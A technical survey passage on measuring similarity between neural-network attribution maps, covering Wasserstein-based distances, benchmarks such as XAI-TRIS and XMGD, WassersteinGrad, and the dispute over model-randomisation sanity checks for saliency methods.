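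**A little stray mass can change the measured size.** Moving 1% of the mass of a round highlight with a radius of 10 pixels to a single pixel 150 pixels away shifts the centre of mass by only 1.5 pixels. But it raises the radius from 10 to about 18, because the radius depends on squared distances. Size normalisation then shrinks the highlight to little more than half its proper size. The distance between the maps with and without the stray pixel is about 0.8, nearly as large as the distance between A and B before rotation.

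A faint background has a similar effect. Suppose that 10% of the mass is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels and the rest is in a central highlight. If the highlight's radius grows from 10 to 20 pixels, the radius of the whole map grows only from about 30 to 35. Dividing by the whole map's radius therefore corrects for an increase of only 14%, although the highlight has doubled in size.

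Removing low scores first helps, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Another option is to measure the centre with a median and the size with the radius that contains half the mass. Both follow the pattern when it moves or grows, so the distance is still invariant, and a single stray pixel doesn't change either of them much. However, the maps are then no longer in the position that minimises W₂. No method can normalise the size of a map whose mass is all at one pixel, because its radius is zero.

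### Existing measures for explanations

No published measure for attribution maps appears to ignore position, size and rotation all at once. The construction described here comes from optimal transport and shape comparison, where researchers have used parts of it to align sheep bones, proteins, storms, and word meanings across languages. A few measures for explanations come close or have similar-sounding properties.

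The closest work is *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods*, which measures whether a graph neural network's explanation stays similar when the graph changes slightly and the prediction doesn't. It uses the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, where "fused" means that the features of matched nodes are compared in addition to the distances within each graph. The nodes have no position in a plane, so there is no shift or rotation to remove. Applying the same idea to images would bring back the computational problems of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

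*Quantifying Explainability with Multi Scale Gaussian Mixture Models* (Rhodes, 2024) compares saliency maps by fitting a mixture of Gaussian bumps to each and computing W₂ between the mixtures. It repeats this with the input at several scales. Using several scales does not make the measure ignore size, and W₂ still depends on where the bumps are.

*Attention IoU* (2025) describes its overlap measure as size-invariant, meaning that the score stays the same when both maps grow together. This makes a result for a small feature, such as eye colour, comparable with one for a large feature, such as hair. The score does change if only one map grows, so the measure does not ignore a difference in size between the two maps.

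*Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (2024) scores how varied an explanation method's maps are across many inputs, rather than comparing two maps. It proves that this score is invariant to rotations and reflections of the space of explanations, in which each whole map is a single point. This invariance does not cover rotating a highlight within an image.

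## What have Wasserstein-based measures found on real explanations?

Few papers have applied Wasserstein distances to attribution maps, and most tested one dataset or one kind of network. Noise in the input of a weather model seems to move the highlights in its maps, and popular attribution methods hardly change their maps when an attack changes the predicted class. On one benchmark, an edge detector scores as well as real attribution methods, even though it never uses the network. Several of these results have simpler explanations than the ones the papers give, and it is often unclear what score unrelated maps would have received.

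### Maps against a known answer

Researchers who generate their own test images know which pixels carry information about the class. The *XAI-TRIS* score measures how far a map's mass must move to reach those pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues used the same distance to test PatternLocal, a method meant to keep suppressor variables out of attribution maps.

A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the answer but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, *x*₁ = *s* + *d*, and a second records only the noise, *x*₂ = *d*. The best model computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a gradient map gives both sensors the same importance, although *x*₂ alone carries no information about *s*. PatternLocal starts from a linear approximation of the network around one input, such as the one LIME produces. It then scores each input by how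 strongly it varies with the approximation's output across similar training examples. Since *x*₂ doesn't vary with *s*, its score is zero.

On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal came much closer to the known shapes than the other attribution methods in two difficult settings. In one, the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and in the other, the shapes appeared at random positions and orientations. When the second setting also had smooth background noise, however, the Sobel and Laplace edge filters matched or outperformed PatternLocal. These filters only compute the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and they succeed because the shapes have sharp outlines and the noise does not. A low earth mover's distance to the known shape therefore shows that a map found the shape, but a map can do this without any information about the model.

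The known answer can also leave out pixels that the network uses. Gjølbye and colleagues want a map to show which inputs relate to the signal, so in the two-sensor example the right score for *x*₂ is zero. But changing *x*₂ changes the output, so a zero is wrong as a description of the model. The benchmark can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what a network relies on, because it gives the better score to a map that omits *x*₂.

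The second benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows six of the nine methods. The distances in pixels are calculated from the normalised scores and the scans' diagonal of about 180 pixels.

| Method | Normalised distance | Distance in pixels | Attribution outside the lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 18 | 89% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.124 | 22 | 93% |
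| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 24 | 96% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 25 | 95% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 30 | 97% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 31 | 97% |

PatternLocal came eighth out of nine, behind both edge filters. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the cause was the many low scores spread across the brain, the haze problem described earlier. When they repeated the comparison using only the image patches that scored above 0.9, PatternLocal came first. The gradient-based methods' results became extremely variable, because their few strongest pixels were in the right place only about half the time. On the brain scans, the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods therefore holds only with this cutoff.

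Gjølbye and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance to tune the methods. For each setting, they ran 200 trials to find the parameters that brought a method's maps closest to the known answer on validation images. This favours adjustable methods, since PatternLocal had four parameters to tune while gradient saliency and DeepLIFT had none. People explaining a real model can't tune this way because they have no known answer.

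### Maps from different networks

Rubiños Rodríguez, Ottavianelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability*, compared retinal scan classifiers that differed only in one small layer, which was a simulated quantum circuit in one network and an ordinary layer in the others. For each scan, they computed SHAP maps, kept the positive scores, scaled them to sum to one and calculated W₁ between the networks' maps. The maps of different networks became more alike as the training set grew.

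More data may lead the networks to the same evidence, but the networks also became far more accurate. As the training set grew from 200 to 30,000 images, validation accuracy at the best learning rate rose from 0.46 to 0.92 for the quantum-inspired network and from 0.53 to 0.92 for the standard network. With little data, two training runs of the *same* network may also produce quite different maps. Rubiños Rodríguez and colleagues trained each network ten times, so the distance between runs of one network would be a natural baseline.

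The paper instead gives an upper limit of 1.39, reached when the two maps have all their mass in opposite corners, and treats it as the value for uncorrelated or opposite maps. Uncorrelated maps would normally score much lower. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are 0.52 apart on average, and unrelated maps that spread their mass widely are closer still. A distance of 0.2 can therefore look like strong agreement on this scale when it is not.

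Distances here are fractions of the image's width, which is a third way of scaling the same quantity. If all the mass in a 64-pixel-wide map moves by 10 pixels, the score is 0.16 here, 0.89 in *XAI-TRIS* and 0.11 in the work on PatternLocal.

#### XMGD: comparing mixtures of bumps

Rhodes and two colleagues at Intel Labs avoid the large transport problem with their mixture distance, XMGD (eXplainable Multi-Scale GMM Distance).

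1. Rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the pixel coordinates to fit a square with sides of length 1.
2. Turn the scores into points. A pixel with score *s* gets *s*/*b* copies, rounded down, where *b* is a chosen bin width. With *b* = 0.1, a score of 0.57 gives five copies and a score of 0.09 gives none.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian bumps to the points. Each bump has a position, a shape and a share of the mass.
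4. Find the cheapest way of moving mass from the bumps of one map to the bumps of the other, using the squared W₂ between two bumps as the cost.
5. Repeat this after smoothing the maps with a 3-by-3 and a 5-by-5 filter, and average the three results.

The cost in step 4 has an exact formula. For two round bumps with widths σ₁ and σ₂ (standard deviations) and centres a distance *d* apart, it simplifies to

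W₂² = *d*² + 2(σ₁ − σ₂)²

If the centres are 0.3 apart and the widths are 0.1 and 0.2, the transport cost is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. With five bumps per map, the transport plan has 25 entries instead of billions. Step 2 also deletes background fainter than the cutoff *b*.

The fitting step introduces a new source of error. Its result depends on where the algorithm starts, so two fits to the same map can differ and have a positive distance between them. Rhodes and colleagues don't report the bin width or the number of bumps they used. The three scales also add little for broad highlights, because averaging over 5 by 5 pixels widens a 20-pixel bump only to 20.05 pixels.

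Rhodes and colleagues tested XMGD on deepfakes, videos with artificially altered faces. The data contained 1,000 real videos and 5,000 fakes from five generators. Seven detector networks and four attribution methods (gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) produced nearly a million maps. The researchers averaged these maps pixel by pixel before comparing them.

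XMGD gave more varied distances between the attribution methods than KL divergence and SSIM did, which Rhodes and colleagues count in its favour. But a measure that returned random numbers would also give varied distances. XMGD also set Integrated Gradients apart from the other methods, as did three tests of how removing pixels affects the detector. This agreement is encouraging, but with four methods, two measures that each picked one at random would agree a quarter of the time.

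In one test, Rhodes and colleagues used detectors trained on fakes from a single generator. For each detector, they calculated the XMGD distances between the maps of the four attribution methods, then checked whether these distances followed the same pattern across detectors.

| Detectors compared | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet and Inception, both trained on DeepFakes | Generator | 0.813 |
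| SqueezeNet trained on DeepFakes, SqueezeNet trained on NeuralTextures | Network | 0.810 |
| Inception trained on DeepFakes, SqueezeNet trained on NeuralTextures | Neither | 0.742 |

The correlations are in the expected order, but each appears to rest on only six pairs of numbers, because four attribution methods have six distances between them. With six pairs, a rough 95% interval around 0.742 runs from −0.17 to 0.97, so the gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The correlation of 0.742 is also high for detectors with nothing in common. Most of it probably arises because the attribution methods differ from one another in similar ways whatever the network. The paper doesn't report the same correlations for KL divergence, so these correlations aren't evidence that XMGD does better.

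One comparison of two 256-by-256-pixel maps took about a minute. A million comparisons would take one such processor nearly two years, so averaging the maps first is hard to avoid. But averaging blurs the highlights if their positions vary between maps.

### Noise that moves the highlights

Essafouri and colleagues studied this smearing in SmoothGrad, which computes gradient maps for many noisy copies of an input and averages them pixel by pixel. Averaging works well if the noise only raises and lowers each pixel's score, but it produces a blur if the noise moves the highlights.

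Their test case was a neural network that forecasts the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. They explained the forecast of rain in Paris by its gradient with respect to the west–east wind at an altitude of roughly 10 km. Moderate noise in the wind data increased the forecast error by less than 1%, but moved the explanation map's centre of mass by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid points. The map's highest point moved by about 32 km. When the network ran five times, with each forecast used as input to the next, the highest point moved by up to 115 km, while the forecast error still rose by less than 1.5%.

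These measurements don't quite establish that highlights move, because a change in the highlights' strength can produce similar results. Suppose a map has two highlights 200 km apart, each with half the mass, and noise changes the shares to 0.55 and 0.45 without moving either highlight. The centre of mass moves by 10 km, and the highest point may jump by 200 km. The optimal transport plan, which Essafouri and colleagues also show as evidence, would likewise move 5% of the mass from one highlight to the other.

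The small forecast error is also hard to interpret. The noise affected only one of 21 input variables and was independent at each grid point, so the network could partly average it out. This wind may also matter little for rain an hour later, in which case an unstable map of it would be less worrying.

The theoretical argument supports the view that attributions really move, at least in some networks. Max pooling can pass the gradient to a neighbouring pixel, as described earlier, but the tested network shrinks its grids with strided convolutions. The paper's second mechanism, which involves attention layers, therefore seems more relevant. In these layers, slightly different inputs can lead the network to group its tokens around different places, and the gradient then follows the new grouping.

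#### Averaging positions instead of scores

WassersteinGrad, which the team proposed in April 2026, replaces the pixel-by-pixel average with a Wasserstein barycentre. This is the map μ with the smallest total squared distance to the noisy maps μ₁, …, μ*ₙ*:

μ* = arg min Σ W₂(μ, μᵢ)²

The barycentre of copies of one pattern in different positions is the same pattern in their average position. The table shows this for three copies of a bump on a strip.

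| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | .25 | .5 | .25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 0 | .25 | .5 | .25 | 0 | 0 |
| Map 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .25 | .5 | .25 |
| Pixel-by-pixel average | .08 | .17 | .17 | .17 | .17 | .17 | .08 |
| Barycentre | 0 | 0 | .25 | .5 | .25 | 0 | 0 |

The barycentre is less suitable if the noise makes the map's mass switch between two distant places. If half the maps have a spike at pixel 2 and half at pixel 8, the barycentre has its spike at pixel 5, where none of the maps has any mass. The paper's theory of the attention mechanism predicts such switches, which is a reason to doubt the barycentre as a remedy.

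WassersteinGrad takes the absolute values of 20 noisy gradient maps, normalises them and computes an approximate barycentre with the Sinkhorn algorithm. A second version multiplies the barycentre by the ordinary gradient to restore the signs. Essafouri and colleagues compared both versions with four standard methods on 100 episodes of heavy rain.

To test faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scoring grid points with interpolated values and checked whether this damaged the forecast more than replacing random points. The barycentre did best, but for forecasts five hours ahead it was effectively tied with SmoothGrad, scoring 0.762 against 0.757 with standard errors of about 0.017.

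The gain in stability looks much larger. Under small changes to the input, the barycentre's pattern, measured with cosine similarity, changed about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's. But the barycentre map is also much smoother, and smooth maps score better on pixel-wise measures. In a separate experiment on 25 episodes, blurring the barycentre more, by raising the strength of the Sinkhorn regularisation from 0.0005 to 0.1, reduced the measured change by a factor of seven. A fair test would blur the SmoothGrad maps to the same degree before comparing the two methods.

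The extra computing time is moderate. WassersteinGrad took 14.6 seconds per map on a laptop graphics card, compared with 7.4 for SmoothGrad. Making the regularisation ten times stronger cut WassersteinGrad's time to 8.4 seconds, and the barycentre was no less faithful in the 25-episode experiment.

### Maps that stay the same when the class changes

A map that explains why a network chose one class should differ from a map that explains why it chose another. *A Rank-Based Wasserstein Distance for Comparing the Contrastive Power of Post-Hoc XAI* (Lenhard, Wagner and Zisgen, 2026) tested this with adversarial images, which look unchanged to a person but make the network predict a different class. It measured a rank-based Wasserstein distance between the maps of the original and altered images. Popular attribution methods produced nearly the same map for both.

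The simplest rank-based distance replaces each score with its rank and treats the ranks as mass. Like a rank correlation, it can compare methods with unrelated score ranges. It also handles negative scores without discarding their sign. The scores (3, 1, −2) have the ranks (3, 2, 1), and flipping all the signs reverses the ranks. The sign matters in a network with two classes, where the gradients of the two class probabilities are exact negatives of each other, so an image's absolute-gradient map is the same for both classes.

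But replacing scores with ranks also flattens a map. The top 1% of pixels hold only about 2% of the total rank, however high their scores are. If a highlight of that size swaps places with average pixels 100 pixels away, W₁ between the rank maps is about 1 pixel, compared with 100 pixels between the original maps if the highlight holds all their mass. If Lenhard and colleagues use ranks in this way, a small distance may be partly due to the measure rather than to similarity between the maps.

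It is also unclear how much the map *should* change. Grad-CAM's map can move from the boxer to the tiger cat because both animals are in the photograph, but an adversarial photograph of a cat that a network labels "toaster" contains no toaster to highlight. The attack may work by changing how the network processes the cat, in which case a faithful map for "toaster" could still highlight the cat. The finding shows that these maps are little help in distinguishing a correct prediction from an attacked one, but not that they misrepresent the network.

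A large distance would also be ambiguous. The attacks on explanations described earlier, which *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) also studies, change the map but not the predicted class. An unstable attribution method could therefore score highly for distinguishing between classes simply because any perturbation changes its maps. To correct for this, one could compare the distance with the distance produced by an equally strong perturbation that leaves the class unchanged.

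### Explanations without a pixel grid

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An explanation scores the nodes or edges, or selects a small part of the graph. The nodes have no fixed order, and a slightly changed graph may have a different number of nodes, so a node in one explanation may have no obvious counterpart in the other. This rules out most pixel-wise measures and the ordinary Wasserstein distance on positions.

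The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids this problem, and its fused version also takes the nodes' features into account. Hohmeier, Fraiman and Moosmüller (2026), in *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space*, classify graphs by comparing them with their closest neighbours, and both versions performed well on several datasets. A common form of the fused cost is

min Σ [ (1 − α) *F*ᵢⱼ + α (*D*ᵢₖ − *D*′ⱼₗ)² ] *P*ᵢⱼ *P*ₖₗ

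where *F*ᵢⱼ is the difference between the features of node *i* in one graph and node *j* in the other, *D* and *D*′ are the distances within each graph, *P* is the transport plan, and α sets how much structure counts relative to features.

Leaving out hydrogen, dimethyl ether is the chain C–O–C and ethanol is C–C–O. Let *F* be 0 for two atoms of the same element and 1 otherwise, and give each atom a third of the mass. Both molecules are three-atom chains with two carbons and one oxygen, so comparing structure alone or features alone gives a cost of zero. No plan can match both at once. Matching the chains pairs two of the three atoms with a different element, for a feature cost of 2/3. Matching the elements distorts the distances, for a structure cost of 4/9. With α = ½, the second plan has the lower cost, and the fused cost is 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

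The consistency measure in *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* (Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance, and current methods did poorly on it. This agrees with the instability of gradient maps for images, but the strength of the result depends on choices that images don't require. Hohmeier and colleagues give every node the same mass, which suits an explanation that selects part of a graph. If an explanation scores each node, the scores could set the masses or be an extra feature, and these can give different distances. Either way, the distance can be zero when an explanation moves from one ring of a molecule to an identical ring elsewhere.

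*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) also measures stability. One version of its score avoids matching nodes by using a graph kernel, a similarity function that here compares the features and surroundings of nodes over several steps along the edges. The stability score adds up an explanation's similarities to the explanations of several perturbed graphs, weighting each similarity by the quality of the perturbed graph's explanation. The paper acknowledges that stability is therefore partly a combination of its two other criteria, fidelity and interpretability. A low score could mean that the explanations differ or that the explanations of the perturbed graphs are poor.

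### How varied a method's explanations are

*Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (AISTATS 2025) presents Wasserstein Globalness, which scores a whole set of explanations, treating each as a single point. It shifts the points so their average is at the origin, then computes the Wasserstein distance from their distribution to a uniform distribution over a ball. The score is 0 if the explanations fill the ball evenly and, after normalisation, 1 if they are all the same.

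The paper requires the score to stay the same under any transformation that preserves the distances between explanations, and to change under some that don't. It illustrates this with artificial explanations, each a single number. The alternatives in the table are the entropy of the explanations and two standard ways of comparing their distribution with the uniform distribution.

| Change to every explanation | Wasserstein Globalness | Entropy | KL divergence | Total variation |
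|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 2.09 | 29.4 | 0.71 |
| Reflection (sign flipped) | 0.43 | 2.09 | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Translation (12 added) | 0.43 | 2.09 | 29.5 | 0.71 |
| Absolute value | 0.60 | 2.09 | undefined | 0.71 |

Reflection and translation preserve all distances, so the score stays at 0.43. Taking absolute values makes the negative values in the explanations positive, which brings the explanations closer together and raises the score to 0.60. Entropy and total variation do not detect this change.

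"Translation" here means adding the same amounts to the scores of every explanation, not moving a highlight across an image. The default distance between two explanations is the L2 distance, so the measure uses transport to compare distributions of maps but compares individual maps pixel by pixel. A method whose highlights vary by a few pixels can therefore look as varied as one whose highlights appear all over the image.

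The paper gives permuting the features as an example of a change that alters distances and that entropy fails to detect. But applying the same permutation to every map leaves all the L2 distances between them unchanged, so Wasserstein Globalness doesn't detect it either. Users can choose another distance between explanations, such as W₁ between maps, which would take position into account. They would also need a suitable replacement for the uniform ball, and solving a transport problem for every pair of maps would make the calculation much slower.

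In the experiments, stronger SmoothGrad noise raised the score, and very strong noise brought it close to 1. On MNIST's handwritten digits, four methods scored between 98.1 and 98.2 on a test that reveals the most important pixels first, but they differed in globalness. When methods perform this similarly, the paper recommends the most global one, because one explanation then covers more images.

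This advice needs some care because the measure depends on the scale of the explanations. All methods in a comparison share one ball, and the largest explanation from any of them sets its radius. A method with small scores therefore has all its points near the centre and looks global, even if its maps highlight different things. Averaging noisy gradients tends to shrink them, so the rise with SmoothGrad may be partly due to smaller values. Putting all methods on a common scale first would remove this effect.

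More global explanations can also be less accurate. In the paper's synthetic dataset, a different feature determines the class in each of two groups of points. Integrated Gradients identified the right feature most often, and its globalness was closest to that of the true explanations. SAGE gives one explanation for the whole dataset, so it has the highest possible globalness but could not be right for both groups.

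The score is also difficult to estimate from a sample for images. The paper's bound on the error contains a term that shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*) for *N* explanations with *d* features. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with 1,000 explanations this factor is still 0.99. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee this.

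## How has the choice of measure changed verdicts on explanation methods?

The best-documented case is the model-randomisation test, which checks whether a method's maps change when researchers randomise a network's learned weights. Maps that stay the same can't be explaining what the network learned, but whether two maps count as the same depends on the similarity measure. Integrated Gradients fails the test if researchers take absolute values before comparing the maps, and passes if they keep the signs. A method that returned random noise would get a nearly perfect score, because its maps would change every time.

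### Which methods passed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the maps for the same images and compared them with those from the original network.

They compared the maps using four measures: Spearman correlation of the absolute scores, Spearman correlation of the signed scores, the image-quality index SSIM, and Pearson correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A gradient here is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the map. HOG divides a map into cells, in this case 16 by 16 pixels, and records how much the brightness in each cell changes in each direction, so the HOG measure mainly compares the directions of edges.

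Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map of a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector.

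For Integrated Gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying each pixel's gradient by its brightness, the result depended on the measure. The bird in one test photograph remained recognisable in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised. SSIM, HOG and Spearman correlation on absolute scores all reflected this similarity to the original maps, but Spearman correlation on signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

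### How the signs decided the verdict on Integrated Gradients

The dispute over signs began with an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). It reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis.

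One was to include pixels whose score is zero for every network. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero to every black pixel, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Once the other scores are absolute values, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps. If a share *q* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the Spearman correlation is

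3*q* / (3*q* + (1 − *q*)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. The workshop paper's correlations of nearly 1 are therefore weak evidence about the network.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized, and stayed there. It didn't reach zero because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute scores in any network. Multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers gave almost the same correlation, 0.42.

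The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. For example, suppose four pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trained network gives them the scores (1, −2, 3, −4) while the random network gives (−1, −2, 3, 4). The absolute scores are identical, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but the correlation of the signed scores is −0.2.

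Normalizing the size of the scores also hid that the total of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as the network became random.

Both verdicts are correct, because absolute and signed scores measure different things. Absolute scores show which pixels have a large effect, and on a sparse image these are mostly the bright ones, whatever the network has learned. Signed scores show which pixels count for or against the class, and this did depend on the weights. Anyone using a heatmap of absolute scores has good reason to worry about the failure, because an untrained network would produce a similar picture. Passing with signed scores doesn't show that the signs are right, and Sundararajan and Taly say explicitly that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

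### Why noise gets the best score

SSIM compares the two maps in small windows and averages the results. For one window, the formula is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + *C*₁) / (μ² + μ′² + *C*₁) × (2 cov + *C*₂) / (σ² + σ′² + *C*₂)

- μ and μ′ are the average scores of the two maps in the window. The first fraction is 1 if they are equal and gets smaller as they move apart.
- σ² and σ′² are the variances of the scores, and cov is their covariance, which is positive if high scores in one map tend to coincide with high scores in the other. The second fraction is 1 for identical windows, close to 0 for unrelated ones and close to −1 if one pattern is the reverse of the other.
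- *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For scores between 0 and 1, common values are 0.0001 and 0.0009.

In the randomisation test, a low SSIM counts in a method's favour. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that random noise gets the lowest expected absolute value of SSIM. It holds the averages and variances fixed and assumes that the expected covariance is not negative, meaning that randomisation doesn't systematically reverse a pattern. Because the covariance appears only in the numerator of the second fraction, the expected absolute value is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is between random noise and any other map. If the averages are equal and both variances are 0.04, for example, SSIM is 0.51 for a covariance of 0.02 and only 0.01 for noise.

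The same argument works for Spearman correlation, whose numerator is the covariance of the ranks. If that covariance can't be negative, the lowest possible correlation is zero, which unrelated noise reaches. Binder and colleagues add that the ranks have a non-negative covariance exactly when the scores do, but this is not true in general. The maps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100) have a Pearson correlation close to 1 but a Spearman correlation of −0.14, so the argument has to assume non-negative covariance for the ranks themselves.

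The argument also applies to mean squared error, where a *high* value counts in the method's favour. If the scores in each map have a mean of zero and a mean square of one, unrelated maps have an error of 2. In the experiments of Binder and colleagues, gradient-based methods came close to this value, which is consistent with the suspicion that the maps these methods produce are mostly noise.

To check that high values of their four similarity measures meant something, Adebayo and colleagues compared real gradient maps with random ones and got values within 0.002 of zero on all four. This shows that high similarity is not an accident, but it also means that a method returning fresh noise each time would pass the test with an almost perfect score.

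Real methods return maps that are only partly noise, but that noise also lowers the similarity. If noise makes up half the variance of each map and is unrelated between the trained and the random network, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 between the underlying patterns drops to 0.4. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise because they can change abruptly between almost identical inputs. A low similarity after randomisation can therefore mean that the method responds to the weights or that its maps are noisy. In the 2023 conference version, Binder and colleagues warn that researchers who tune an attribution method on this test may select a noisier one.

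SSIM can also overstate similarity. If both maps are almost flat in a window, with variances of 0.0001, *C*₂ dominates the second fraction and SSIM is 0.82 even when the faint patterns are unrelated. Large, nearly empty areas can therefore make two maps look similar, as they can with some pixel-wise measures. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients kept a high SSIM in the randomisation test, although Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM on signed maps.

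### A second test with the opposite result

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using three networks. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores in each map, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the image. If a map gives its highest scores to the regions that matter most to the network, the network's score for the class should drop quickly.

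A researcher who used only a randomisation test would recommend different explanation methods from one who used only an occlusion test. Guided Backpropagation did badly on randomisation, and Binder and colleagues group LRP with it. But on occlusion, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients.

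Binder and colleagues concede that the partly blurred images in the occlusion test are implausible inputs and that altering the regions in another way could give different results. The blurring may also favour Guided Backpropagation for a reason that has little to do with the network. The method's maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and blurring a region removes its edges. An edge detector would have been a useful baseline because it might also have done well.

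Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its pattern when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should have low scores before and after randomisation. Many networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, and so did the LRP map.

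Even without skip connections, strong signals tend to stay strong. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into one neuron through random weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of matching it.

These arguments explain why the similarity should not fall to zero halfway through the test. They are less convincing for the end of the test, when the lower layers are random too. A random convolutional network still responds to edges, so we should expect some resemblance, but the maps of Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. That remains evidence against using the method to find out what a particular network has learned.

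### Can the test still reject anything?

Binder and colleagues don't reject the idea behind the test. They conclude that researchers should use the similarity score only to detect whether randomisation affects the maps, not to rank the methods that pass, because a lower score among those methods may only mean more noise.

But a yes-or-no test needs a threshold. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that the maps of all the methods it tested changed to some degree, so all of them passed, including Guided Backpropagation. If any change counts as a pass, the test rejects almost no methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, randomised the last three layers of a network and found that the maps of a new method called SplitLRP had a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. It treats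 the test as a complementary diagnostic, given criticism by Binder and colleagues.

Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT, a variant of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before the comparison, as SmoothGrad does. As the noise argument predicts, the averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP. But the largest difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Either the averaging left a lot of noise in the maps, or noise accounts for only a small part of the difference.

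The other repair, Efficient MPRT, computes the entropy of a histogram of each map's scores, instead of comparing the two maps with each other. It then measures the percentage by which entropy rises when the whole network is randomised. The reasoning is that a random network should produce a less informative map. This test ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods, the reverse of the original verdict. However, the histogram contains no positions, so Efficient MPRT would record no change if randomisation moved a highlight from the dog to the sky without changing its scores.

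Hedström and colleagues compared the reliability of three versions of the test by checking whether each version's results held up under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original version was not the best in any of 16 settings, but many of the differences were small. The highest score in any setting was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

Changing the images can also reverse the verdict. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, a random network has little to highlight besides the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images of several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and several objects for the random one, so both methods passed.

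The 2018 verdict is still in circulation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, includes the failure of Guided Backpropagation and calls the randomisation test necessary but not sufficient. Other recent papers show how much room for choice remains:

- *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares the maps of a trained and a fully random network on 100 ImageNet images. The average Pearson correlation is 0.28, the cosine similarity is 0.36 and the intersection over union is 0.04. The last value suggests that the maps have almost nothing in common, while the cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated maps would get.
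- With some methods, a random network produces a constant map, for which a correlation is undefined. *Playing the network backward* (2026) sets the similarity to zero in such cases, which gives LIME the best possible score by convention. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports the value as undefined.
- For a steering network, the latter paper finds that the rank correlation falls to 0.44 partway through and then *rises* to 0.56 when all the weights are random. The verdict can therefore depend on where the randomisation stops.

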